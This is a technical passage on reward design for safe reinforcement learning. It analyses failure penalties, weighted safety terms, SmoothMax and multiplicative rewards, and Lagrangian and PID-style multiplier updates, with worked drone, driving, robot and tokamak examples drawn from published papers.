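One of the three usual alternatives to a larger penalty is a survival bonus, a constant b added to the reward at every step. It lowers the required penalty by about b/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a bonus of 0.1 lowers it by about 10 points. In tasks where success ends the episode, the bonus causes the opposite problem by rewarding delay. A drone that nets half a point per step by hovering can collect 50 points at the same γ, so it will not land unless landing is worth more.

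Another option is to clip the reward at zero, replacing any negative total for a step with 0, as some developers of walking robots do. The learner then can't avoid negative rewards by failing early, because there are none. But clipping also removes information about how large an error is. A drone 5 metres off course and a drone 50 metres off course may both score zero, so the reward doesn't favour the smaller error.

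In the remaining remedy, constraints as terminations, the designer keeps the task reward positive and ends the episode when the plant violates a limit, so the penalty is the loss of all later reward. In the example with γ = 0.99 and ten steps to failure, a controller can gain at most about 11.5 points by leaving the kernel. No explicit penalty is necessary if every safe state is worth more than that, which requires a steady reward of about 0.115 points per step. A milder version ends the episode with a probability that grows with the violation. A drone slightly inside the forbidden margin might face a 10% chance of termination per step and so lose a tenth of its expected future reward. *MOPA* defines an "early terminated" decision process along these lines, with the same optimal value function as the constrained problem it replaces. The method backfires when the reward is mostly negative,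 because ending the episode then avoids further negative reward.

### Checking a published reward

In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, by Al Tasim and Sun (2026), a simulated 2.6-kilogram drone follows a set path through turbulent wind. A conventional controller provides most of the control, and a learned policy adds corrections to its thrust and torques. For flights at constant altitude, the policy loses one point per step for each metre of horizontal error and one for each metre of vertical error, plus small amounts for large or abrupt corrections. It gains a survival bonus of 0.05 per step. Hitting the ground or tilting too far ends the flight and incurs a 100-point penalty. The discount factor is 0.99.

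By the rule above, crashing gives a higher return than continuing once the net loss stays above 100 × (1 − 0.99) = 1 point per step. With the survival bonus included, that corresponds to about 1.05 metres of total error. The bonus has little effect, equivalent to adding only 5 points to the crash penalty.

Al Tasim and Sun report horizontal tracking errors at several wind speeds, from which one can estimate the penalty needed in each case.

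| Mean wind | Error, conventional controller | Penalty needed | Error, trained policy | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 m | 60 | 0.51 m | 46 |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 m | 91 | 0.59 m | 54 |
| 10 m/s | 1.48 m | 143 | 0.76 m | 71 |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 m | 269 | 1.03 m | 98 |

These estimates are rough. The reported errors are root-mean-square values, which are at least as large as the average error that the reward penalizes, but the estimates leave out vertical error and the penalties for corrections.

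The penalty of 100 leaves the trained policy a comfortable margin in winds up to 10 metres per second, but almost none at 12, the strongest wind in training. The columns for the conventional controller also matter, because a policy that adds no correction flies exactly like that controller, and training begins somewhere near there. In the two strongest winds, an untrained policy would score better by crashing. Training evidently overcame this, since the final policy tracked better than the conventional controller in all 225 matched flights. Flying well also scored better than crashing, and the milder winds in the training mix may have helped the policy learn to fly well.

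Al Tasim and Sun also flew the finished policy in winds of 13 to 15 metres per second, where its error averaged 1.30 metres. By the same estimate, an error that large calls for a penalty of about 125. The penalty used in training was smaller, but this did not matter in those tests because the finished policy was no longer learning from the reward. Anyone training in such winds should raise the penalty first.

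### Estimating the penalty without a model

The formula for p* requires the longest time to failure and the worst safe return, and both are hard to obtain for a complicated plant. Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for a penalty that depends on coarser properties. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends either safely or unsafely, and they allow random motion, so a "safe" policy is one that makes an unsafe ending as improbable as possible. Their Minmax penalty, written as a positive amount, is

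(r_max − r_min) × D/C,

or the largest ordinary cost of a step if that is greater. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending, and in their scheme it is 1 for deterministic tasks. Two policies cannot differ in task reward by more than (r_max − r_min) × D. If the less safe one fails more often by at least C, a penalty above the formula's value outweighs any such difference. In the four-state example D is 2 and C is 1, which gives the penalty of 2 found above.

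Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty larger than the one their formula gives yields a safe policy. They also state that any smaller penalty yields an unsafe policy, but this cannot be true in general, because the formula sometimes gives a penalty larger than necessary. Suppose the goal and the hazard are each one step from the start, each step reduces the reward by one point, and a dead-end corridor lies ten steps from the goal. The formula gives a penalty of 10 because of the corridor, although any penalty above 1 keeps a robot at the start out of the hazard.

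Since D and C are also hard to measure, the practical algorithm doesn't use them. Learners of this kind already estimate the value of each state they visit. The algorithm tracks the highest and lowest estimates so far and applies the difference between them as the penalty whenever the plant enters an unsafe state. If random accidents continue, the lowest estimate falls and the penalty rises, with no upper limit set by the rule. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group, presents the same idea as an addition to any learning algorithm, with no new settings to tune.

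In the 2023 experiments, a simulated robot drove to goals among hazards, and touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. The standard learning algorithm TRPO and two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero all learned to collect reward quickly but collided often. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less often and earned a lower return. The main comparison did not include TRPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty, so it is good evidence that −1 was too small but weaker evidence that learning the penalty works better than setting it by hand.

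Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive bounds for a whole set of weights. Their tasks have a required end state, a limit to respect on the way and something to minimise, such as fuel. The reward is a sum of four terms:

- α for reaching the end state
- β times a guidance signal
- −λ for breaking the limit, which ends the episode
- μ times the running cost, with μ negative or zero

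For a deterministic plant without discounting, they prove that the best policy for this reward also solves the original problem if λ > α, β = 0 and μ > −α/τ, where τ is the largest total running cost of a policy that meets all the requirements. The condition on μ ensures that the reward for finishing always exceeds the penalty for running cost. The condition on λ covers a controller that finishes and breaks the limit in the same step, which would receive both the reward α and the penalty λ.

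To find τ, Ni and colleagues first train on easier versions of the task. They train a policy to finish as fast as possible, first without the limit and then with it, and measure the resulting policy's running cost. These versions use discounting to reward speed, so the penalty must satisfy a stricter condition, λ > αγ^(t_c − t_max), where t_c is the shortest finishing time without the limit and t_max is the time allowed. Each stage starts from the previous stage's policy, which also lets them drop the guidance reward at the end.

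The tests used three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks within 25 steps without colliding. In the first task, the aim was to finish as fast as possible. With α = 10, the penalty λ was 12.5, just above its bound. A penalty a tenth as large led to more collisions. One ten times as large prevented collisions but made the agents slower and more likely to leave landmarks uncovered. In a second task, where the aim was to make as few moves as possible, a penalty ten times the near-bound value again prevented collisions but led the agents to make extra moves.

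The tests do not cleanly confirm the whole theory. Ni and colleagues also give an upper bound for the guidance weight in the discounted task, β < αγ^t_max(1 − γ)²/(2ρ(1 − γ^t_max)), where ρ is the largest size of the guidance signal. With their settings, and a signal that exceeds 1 near the landmarks, the bound is below 0.002. They used 0.035, which they describe as close to the bound. The results for the penalty weight are still informative, but each rests on three random seeds.

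### A penalty for leaving the target

The same reasoning can be used to enforce performance requirements. In *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023) want a plant to reach a goal region within a given settling time and stay there for a given number of steps. The size of the region sets the permitted steady-state error. They keep the designer's existing bounded reward and add two corrections: a bonus for every step inside the region and a penalty for leaving it.

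They then choose a return σ that only an acceptable run can exceed. A run that never reaches the region can do no better than receive the highest outside reward at every step forever, so σ must be at least the return from doing so. The bonus must be small enough that a late arrival cannot reach σ and large enough that an early arrival can. The exit penalty must be large enough to keep the return below σ if the plant leaves the region too soon, even if it comes back on the next step. After training, an engineer can run the policy once from the chosen starting state and compare its return with σ. This check needs no model of the plant, but it certifies the policy only from that starting state, and only if the plant is deterministic.

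The resulting values can be very large. In one test, a pendulum had to swing upright within 500 steps and stay there until step 1,000. Its ordinary reward lies between about −16 and 0 per step. With γ = 0.99, the procedure gave a bonus of about 15,200 per step and an exit penalty of about 35 billion. That penalty is roughly the product of the points a run can collect by settling in the region, around 1.5 million, and the factor by which discounting shrinks a penalty at step 1,000, about 23,000.

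All five training sessions produced a policy that met the requirements, but returns during training fell as the policies improved. This happened because the pendulum reached the upright position more often, and random exploratory actions then knocked it out again, incurring penalties in the billions. Someone watching only the training curve might have stopped the run.

The learner in the pendulum experiment stored its estimates in a table. De Lellis and colleagues also trained a neural network to land a simulated spacecraft, with a penalty of about 7 billion for leaving the landing pad, and again all five sessions succeeded. But during training the simulator stopped each episode once the craft had landed, so the craft never left the pad and the network never had to learn from the penalty. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a neural network can learn from a penalty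 that large.

### Why an enormous penalty is a poor default

Under the theorem, no penalty is too large, but Ni and colleagues found in an experiment that a penalty ten times the necessary size did harm. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes an optimal controller with exact values, but training does not produce an optimal controller or exact values.

With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps to failure, the threshold is 418,000. If the task gives at most one point per step, the largest possible task return is 10. A 1% error in the network's estimate of the penalty is about 4,000 points, or roughly 400 times that return, so it hides the differences between good and bad flying.

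A neural network also generalises between similar states, and states on opposite sides of the viability kernel's edge can be almost identical. In theory, the values on the two sides are independent, so larger penalties do no harm. In a network, the penalty also lowers the estimated values of safe states near the edge, making them look dangerous. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold for such approximations, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for controllers that use them. In their satellite example, with no task reward and a penalty of 1, safe states are worth 0 and some states where failure is unavoidable are worth only about 0.005 less.

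A huge penalty also hinders exploration. A policy that still acts largely at random crashes often near a wall, so it learns to stay away before it has learned to fly precisely. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties of up to 5 points in a grid world with lava, the larger ones took longer to train and the smaller ones produced unsafe policies. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Raising the discount factor or penalizing failure earlier reduces the penalty needed, often by more than a designer could reduce it by fine-tuning.

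Large penalties are harmless only if the plant is also deterministic. If gusts can make any policy fail, every policy sometimes incurs the penalty, and raising it can change which policy is best. Suppose a faster route earns two points more than a slower one before penalties, but crashes on 1% of flights instead of 0.5%. A penalty above 400 makes the slower route better, and a still larger one may make it better not to take off.

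## Adding task and safety terms into one score

A large failure penalty suits a plant that must never fail. Most limits are less absolute. A car may briefly exceed the speed limit, and a drone may spend a few steps inside the margin around a wall. Designers usually give each kind of violation a weight and subtract it from the task reward at every step:

r = r_task − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …

The algorithm then has a single number to maximise, and the weights decide how it trades the task against safety.

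### A weight is an exchange rate

With a weight of 50 on each violation, the best policy accepts one more violation whenever that gains more than 50 points of task reward. Whether 50 is strict depends on how quickly task reward accumulates. The Caltech drone receives up to 20 points for every step it hovers at its target. Suppose its designers had subtracted a weighted penalty for each step inside the margin, and a shortcut spent ten steps there but reached the target 30 steps sooner. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut would gain about 600 points of task reward, so the best policy would take it at any weight below about 60. The drone would take the shortcut at a weight of 50, even though that penalty is much larger than the 20-point reward for a step at the target.

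The weight determines how much task reward offsets one safety violation, but not how many violations occur. If someone moves the targets closer together, the number of violations that gives the best score changes, even if the weight stays the same. A designer who wants at most five violating steps per flight has to find a suitable weight by experiment.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

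In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out how published reward functions for self-driving cars weigh safety against progress. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return for a car that stays parked with the return for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The car that crashed earned the higher return in seven of the nine.

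They also calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and let the rest end in a crash halfway. The break-even value of p satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return without discounting. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) completed trips plus half a trip, so the car covers

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

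between collisions.

Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 1,000 points if it crashes. A successful trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway earns −950 and a parked car earns nothing. Driving and parking score the same when there are 9.5 successful trips for each crash, or one collision every 100 kilometres. For a reward this simple, that distance is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. A designer who will accept one collision in a million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of 10 million points. With a penalty of 40, a car that crashed halfway through every trip would still outscore a parked one.

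None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would score a car as worth deploying if it crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues roughly estimated. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety doesn't matter, and all of them date from 2017 to 2020.

Collision penalties this low have a practical purpose, because a realistic penalty could teach an untrained policy to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or gradually raising the weight on collisions to its true value. The final weight would then express how much risk people accept. But all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

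Another of their proposals is to express every term in money, which would make weights unnecessary. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Other prices are harder to set, such as the price of breaking a traffic law. Adding terms together can also cause problems. A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty penalize the same dent twice. A term for the fraction of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi, but no weight on that term would score it higher than the first.

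### Policies that no weight selects

Even a designer who tries every weight may never find the policy they want. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) demonstrate this in *Position* with the problem of choosing x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x ≤ ε. Here cos x can represent the task error and sin x the amount of violation. Increasing x reduces the error and increases the violation, so the best permitted choice is where sin x = ε. For ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6, or 30 degrees, where the error is 0.87.

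Now drop the limit and minimise cos x + c sin x instead, for some fixed weight c.

| Weight c | Score at 0° | Score at 30° | Score at 90° | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 90°, twice the permitted violation |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.577 | 90°, twice the permitted violation |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | tie between 0° and 90° |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0°, no violation but the largest error |

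Every weight leads to one end of the range or the other. A weight of 0.577 makes the slope of the score zero at exactly 30 degrees, the wanted solution, but the score there is a maximum, so that solution has the highest, and therefore worst, score in the range.

The trade-off curve gives the best performance attainable at each level of safety. Minimizing a weighted sum of error and violation misses any part of the curve that bulges away from the origin, where both would be zero. If the curve is a quarter circle that bulges this way, for example, points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and the lowest line that touches the quarter circle touches it at an end, so no choice of weights selects a point between the ends. A designer usually can't check for a bulge in advance, because drawing the curve requires solving the constrained problem first.

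A controller that may act at random can avoid the bulge. If it chooses 0 degrees on half its runs and 90 degrees on the other half, its average violation is 0.5 and its average error is 0.5, which is better than 0.87. A limit on the average violation permits this. When random policies are allowed, the trade-off curve of a CMDP has no such bulges, but it can have straight stretches, which also cause problems for fixed weights.

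Suppose a shortcut earns a drone two more points than the safe route but leads to a crash on 10% of flights, while the safe route never does. If the permitted crash risk is 1%, the best policy takes the shortcut on a random tenth of flights. With a crash penalty of p, the shortcut's expected score is 2 − 0.1p higher than the safe route's. A drone that maximizes this score never takes the shortcut if p is above 20, and always takes it if p is below 20, crashing at ten times the permitted rate. At exactly 20, every mixture of the two routes has the same expected score, so maximizing it doesn't single out the best mixture. Massiani and colleagues leave such risk budgets to the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs).

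*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which nothing can fail. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions at the next step, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. If it picks between its two options at random each time, it achieves the best possible result, spending a third of its time in each place.

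To turn this into a weighted sum, pay the robot one point per step at the base and some weight per step in each region:

- If one region has the higher weight, the robot does best never to visit the other.
- If the weights are equal and below 1, it returns to the base every second step. The regions then share half its time, when they need two thirds.
- If the weights are equal and above 1, it settles in one region and stays there.
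- If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns one point wherever the robot is. All policies tie, including the one that never leaves the first region it enters.

### Where fixed weights are enough

In all these examples, the limit lies between zero and the level the controller would reach without a safety term. If the limit is zero, the desired policy is at the end of the trade-off curve, and a large weight leads to it. In the cosine problem with ε = 0, any weight above 1 gives the right answer. The penalty threshold of Massiani and colleagues is a version of this for plants that must never fail, and it explains how a crude penalty can work well despite the problems described above.

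Fixed weights also suit preferences that have no natural limit. Freitag and colleagues put energy use and smoothness in this group, and Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties may be the better tool for soft preferences. An engineer who would accept slightly jerkier motion for slightly faster work already has at least a vague exchange rate between the two in mind.

That leaves firm limits above zero, such as a maximum share of time spent over a temperature. Ramirez and colleagues object that using a weight instead makes it easier to relax such a limit unnoticed. Anyone reading the specification can notice if a company raises a limit from 5 to 10, but lowering a weight from 2 to 1.5 looks like routine tuning, even though it also relaxes the requirement. This seems a good reason to write the limit down even if the engineers then train with a weight.

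Fixed weights also take a lot of computation to tune. Ramirez and colleagues describe a classification network that could use only half its parameters. Finding a suitable weight by repeatedly halving the search interval took seven full training runs. Tuning is harder in a control problem with several safety terms, because the weights interact and the designer has to choose them together.

### A search over 63 sets of weights

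Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, used a search program to tune the penalty weights. Their simulated Mini-Cheetah, a four-legged robot from MIT, had to follow commands for speed and turning rate. It received one penalty when its body tilted by 15 degrees or more, another when its centre of mass dropped to 30 centimetres or lower, and a third when its feet touched the ground out of rhythm. The program trained the robot with 63 different sets of weights, each time using TQC, a standard algorithm without constraints.

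Kim and colleagues list the five best sets of weights. Among them, the weight on foot rhythm ranges from 0.148 to 4.92, a roughly thirtyfold difference. In the top set, the weight on a low body is 0.299. The task reward subtracts 0.1 times the squared speed error, so one step with the body too low reduces the score as much as one step at 1.7 metres per second off the commanded speed. That seems strict, given that the commands only ranged from −1 to 2 metres per second.

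Even so, TQC had difficulty keeping the low-body cost within its limit of 2.5% of steps. Of the five sets of weights, the one that came closest to the limit also had the lowest task reward. Kim and colleagues' own algorithm, which takes the limits as constraints, met all three limits.

The comparison is weaker evidence against weighted sums than it seems, because the search program ranked sets of weights by task reward alone. A set that kept the robot upright but made it slightly less accurate would have ranked lower and might not have made the top five. The experiment shows what happens when someone tunes safety weights for performance, which is probably common. A fairer test would have searched for the highest task reward among the sets that met the limits.

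### Learning the task before the full reward

A reward can have sensible weights and still be hard to learn from, which is why Freitag and colleagues taught their robot arms the task first. The reward in those experiments was

r = (1 − w) × r_task + w × r_behaviour,

so the exchange rate between the two parts is w/(1 − w). A weight of 0.25 makes a point of behaviour worth a third of a point of task reward, and a weight of 0.75 makes it worth three points.

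In the two-stage curriculum, the weight w stays at 0 during the first stage and then rises steadily to its target over 200,000 steps. The algorithm stores the two parts of the reward separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience with the current weight and keep learning from it.

The curriculum's large advantage on the arm tasks came at a target weight of 0.25. At 0.5, the curriculum and ordinary training both did worse, though the curriculum was still ahead. At 0.75, both almost never succeeded. The curriculum also raised the average success rate of a simulated mobile robot from 52.4% to 65.8%. The exact timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough to learn the task.

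The collapse at 0.75 is a reminder that a curriculum can help the learner avoid getting stuck in a poor policy, such as sitting still to save energy, but does not change the final exchange rate. If that rate is high enough, sitting still may be the best policy. Freitag and colleagues also postponed only soft preferences. If the postponed terms were safety penalties, the first stage would not penalize violations, which is fine in a simulator but hard to justify on real hardware.

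### Scoring by the worst term

In an ordinary sum, excellent performance on one term can make up for terrible performance on another. One alternative is to score the controller mainly by its worst term, which can find policies that a weighted sum misses. In the cosine problem, minimising the larger of cos x and 1.73 sin x gives 30 degrees, because the two quantities are equal there, but the designer still has to find the factor of 1.73.

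Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, used a softened version of this for TCV, an experimental fusion device in Lausanne. TCV holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and a policy trained in simulation sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The reward converts each error, for instance in the plasma's shape or electric current, into a component x between 0 and 1. It then combines the components with a function called SmoothMax:

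S = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ).

With α = 0, the score is the ordinary weighted average. A negative α shifts the emphasis to the lowest component, and when α is below about −5, the score nearly equals that component. For example, two equally weighted components of 0.9 and 0.3 have an average of 0.6, but with α = −5 their score is 0.33. Raising the lower component to 0.4 raises the score to 0.44.

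With this formula, raising the better component from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers the score from 0.328 to 0.321, because the better component then has even less influence on the average. A designer who wants every improvement to raise the score should check for this. SmoothMax also scores each time step separately, and the algorithm adds up the scores over time, so good steps can make up for bad ones.

Tracey and colleagues used SmoothMax throughout and did not compare it with a plain sum. They varied how strictly each component penalized errors. In the simple task of holding the plasma in a fixed shape, their stricter reward gave full marks only for zero error and halved the error at which the component dropped to 0.1. The average errors in the plasma's boundary were as follows.

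| Controller | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but made it somewhat larger on the real device. Each figure for the device comes from a single experiment, so the difference might be chance. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range the policy had trained on, and that the more precise controller performed worse under those conditions.

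A harder task was forming a "snowflake", a plasma shape with two X-points (places where the field that shapes the plasma cancels out) close together. In simulation, the original reward left an average error of 0.67 centimetres in the positions of these points. Training with a strict reward from the start mostly failed, with an error of 1.20 centimetres, because a policy that hadn't yet found the right shape received almost no reward for getting closer. As with the robot arms, the order of training made a large difference. Training with the original reward first and the strict one afterwards cut the error to 0.29 centimetres, compared with 0.54 for the same amount of extra training without the strict reward.

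On TCV itself, the X-point error was 1.74 centimetres, compared with 3.66 in an earlier experiment. The comparison leaves out the end of the run, when the plasma began to oscillate vertically and the controller lost it 0.58 seconds after taking over.

### Multiplying penalties instead of adding them

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained simulated cars with a reward that multiplies:

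r = (route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

The whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and below 1 while it breaks that rule. A serious infraction such as a collision ends the episode. T is 1 for a collision or for running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

If speeding has a factor of 0.5, a speeding car earns half the points for that stretch of road, and it can't earn the rest later because it covers each stretch only once. An untrained car can't avoid breaking some rules, such as limits on jerky driving, so the factors for those rules have to stay above zero. Otherwise the car would earn nothing early on and have nothing to learn from.

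Jaeger and colleagues compared this with the reward from Roach, an older driving system, which adds terms for speed, position and orientation. With Roach's reward, a car standing at a red light received the full speed reward because the desired speed was zero. Some policies learned to stay stopped at the green light and wait for the next red one. A fixed total of 100 points per route removes that incentive.

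The two rewards also responded differently to batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over in each update. The table shows driving scores, which are the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (added terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (multiplied terms) | 21 | 38 |

If each reward gets the batch size that suits it, CaRL leads by only four points, which is small compared with the variation between training runs. Its advantage is tolerating large batches, which lets many simulators run in parallel. With 300 million steps of experience and a still larger batch, CaRL scored 64. A planner with hand-written rules and advance knowledge of the traffic scenarios scored 73. CaRL's reward also closely resembles the driving score, which helps it on this measure.

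CaRL's reward would fail the parked-car test of Knox and colleagues because it scores a car that crashes halfway above one that never moves. The car that crashes earns 50 points and loses 1 as a crash penalty, T, while the parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that policies early in training would not learn to stay put. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of points for the rest of the route, and this loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. With 2% of the route left, a car that crashes loses three points, two for the remaining route and one for the penalty. The reward is useful for finding better ways to drive, but an operator could not use it to decide whether a car is safe enough to put on the road.

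### Training one policy for many weights

A designer can also choose the weights after training by making them an input to the policy. The weights vary at random during training, and the policy learns to behave appropriately for each combination. The designer can then try different settings without retraining, which removes much of the work of tuning.

Self-driving researchers use this idea to produce a variety of drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) builds on GIGAFLOW, a 2025 Apple project in which simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves. The newer policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without recordings of human drivers. They showed the range of driving styles that the reward settings were meant to produce, and they negotiated intersections without collisions in specially built scenarios. But they ignored stop signs, relied too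 heavily on other cars to cooperate, and fell short of GIGAFLOW's results on two benchmarks. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained this way may be unable to coordinate safely with people because they have only met each other.

At any one setting of the weights, such a policy is still limited by the weighted sum, so the patrolling robot would neglect a region whichever weights its designer picked. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the weights change while the robot works. When the robot has spent too little time in a region, that region's weight rises until the robot goes there, and then falls again. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the robot meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible performance. Unlike a policy with fixed weights, this method requires the robot to keep track of its time in each region after deployment.

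## Adjusting the safety weight during training

Kim and colleagues' program trained its walking robot 63 times to search for good safety weights. The Lagrangian method searches within a single training run. The designer sets a limit on the cost, and the algorithm raises the weight while the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. A weight adjusted this way is called a multiplier, usually written λ.

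### The Lagrangian update

The method takes its name from the Lagrangian, an expression that combines the expected return J_r, the expected total cost J_c and the limit d:

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm changes the policy to raise L and changes the multiplier to lower it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total cost.
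2. Subtract the limit from this average.
3. Multiply the difference by a step size η and add it to the multiplier, so that λ becomes max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).
4. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, using r − λc as the reward.

In a hypothetical example, a drone is allowed at most 10 steps per flight inside the margin around a wall. With a fixed weight λ, the best policy would spend 30 − 5λ steps there, or none once λ reaches 6, so a weight of 4 meets the limit exactly. Each policy update moves the number of steps in the margin only halfway from its current value to the best policy's value. The weight starts at 0 and changes with a step size of 0.2.

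| Round | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier | Cost after the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +20 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | +10 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 11.25 |

The multiplier reaches the right value in the first round, but the policy hasn't adapted to it yet. The measured cost is still too high in round 2, so the multiplier rises to 6. By round 4 the cost is only half the limit, which probably means the drone is taking needless detours. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cost goes over the limit again.

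In this example the swings die out. Halving the step size makes them gentler, but the drone starts with four rounds over the limit instead of two. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations and one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overly cautious.

### Stating a limit instead of a weight

A designer who sets a limit on violations no longer has to decide how much task reward a violation is worth. Multiplying the drone's task reward by ten makes a fixed weight of 4 ten times too small. A learned multiplier would climb to 40, though it would take longer with the same step size.

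The final multiplier also shows how much return the drone would gain if the limit were loosened slightly. The textbook calls it "a learned price of constraint violation". At a multiplier of 4, allowing the drone one more step inside the margin would gain about four points of return. If the multiplier settles at zero, the limit doesn't reduce return, because the best policy for the task already meets it. A multiplier that keeps rising suggests that no policy can meet the limit, or at least that training hasn't found one. Implementations often cap the multiplier for this reason. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the cap at 10.

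A multiplier still has only one value at a time, so if no fixed weight selects the desired policy, the multiplier may never settle. In an earlier example, a shortcut earned two extra points but caused a crash on 10% of flights, and the permitted crash rate was 1%. The multiplier would hover around 20, and the policy would switch between always and never taking the shortcut. The crash rate could average 1% over training, but the final policy would crash on either 10% of flights or none.

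### Reward constrained policy optimisation

Tessler and colleagues used the multiplier in algorithms that learn a value estimate alongside the policy. Their method, reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO, 2019), trains both on the penalised reward r − λc. Its theory assumes that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adjust.

ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduces one of their experiments, in which the two-legged HalfCheetah has to run while keeping its average motor torque below a limit. With fixed weights of 10 and 100, the robot applied no torque and stayed still. With weights of 0 and 0.00001, it moved its legs frantically and tumbled. With a learned multiplier, it moved forward steadily within the limit.

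The post also shows that a weight transfers poorly between implementations. A weight of 0.1 reduced the reward to −0.4 in the original experiments, but a weight ten times larger still left a reward of about 1,500 in the reproduction. The post suggests that PPO, which limits how much the policy can change in one update, weakened the penalty's effect.

However, the code printed in the post updates the multiplier by subtracting the multiplier itself from the measured torque, whereas the formula subtracts the limit. If the experiments used that code, the multiplier would have drifted towards the average torque regardless of the limit, and the good result would be weak evidence for the method.

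### Damping the oscillation

The Lagrangian update adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to explain the oscillation. In round 3 of the drone example, the cost is exactly at the limit, but the multiplier is still 6 because of the 30 excess steps in the first two rounds. It starts to fall only in round 4, when the cost is already down to half the limit.

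Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy in 2020, borrowed from the PID controllers common in industry. If e is the current cost minus the limit, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_p e + K_i × (sum of all e so far) + K_d × (change in e)).

The proportional term, K_p e, depends only on the current excess and becomes zero when the excess does. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, even before the cost reaches the limit, and lowers it while the cost is falling. In the drone example, where K_i is 0.2, adding a proportional term with K_p = 0.2 is enough to stop the swings.

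| Measured cost in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral term only | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 11.3 |
| Integral and proportional terms | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

These gains suit this example. Zhang and colleagues object that gains tuned for one task rarely work well on another. They propose a method based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It makes two changes.

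One is a moving target. At the start of training the policy is usually far over the limit, and demanding full compliance at once makes the multiplier jump. ADRC's target instead starts at the current cost and glides down to the limit. If the cost starts at 60 and is not yet changing, and the limit is 25, the target at time t is

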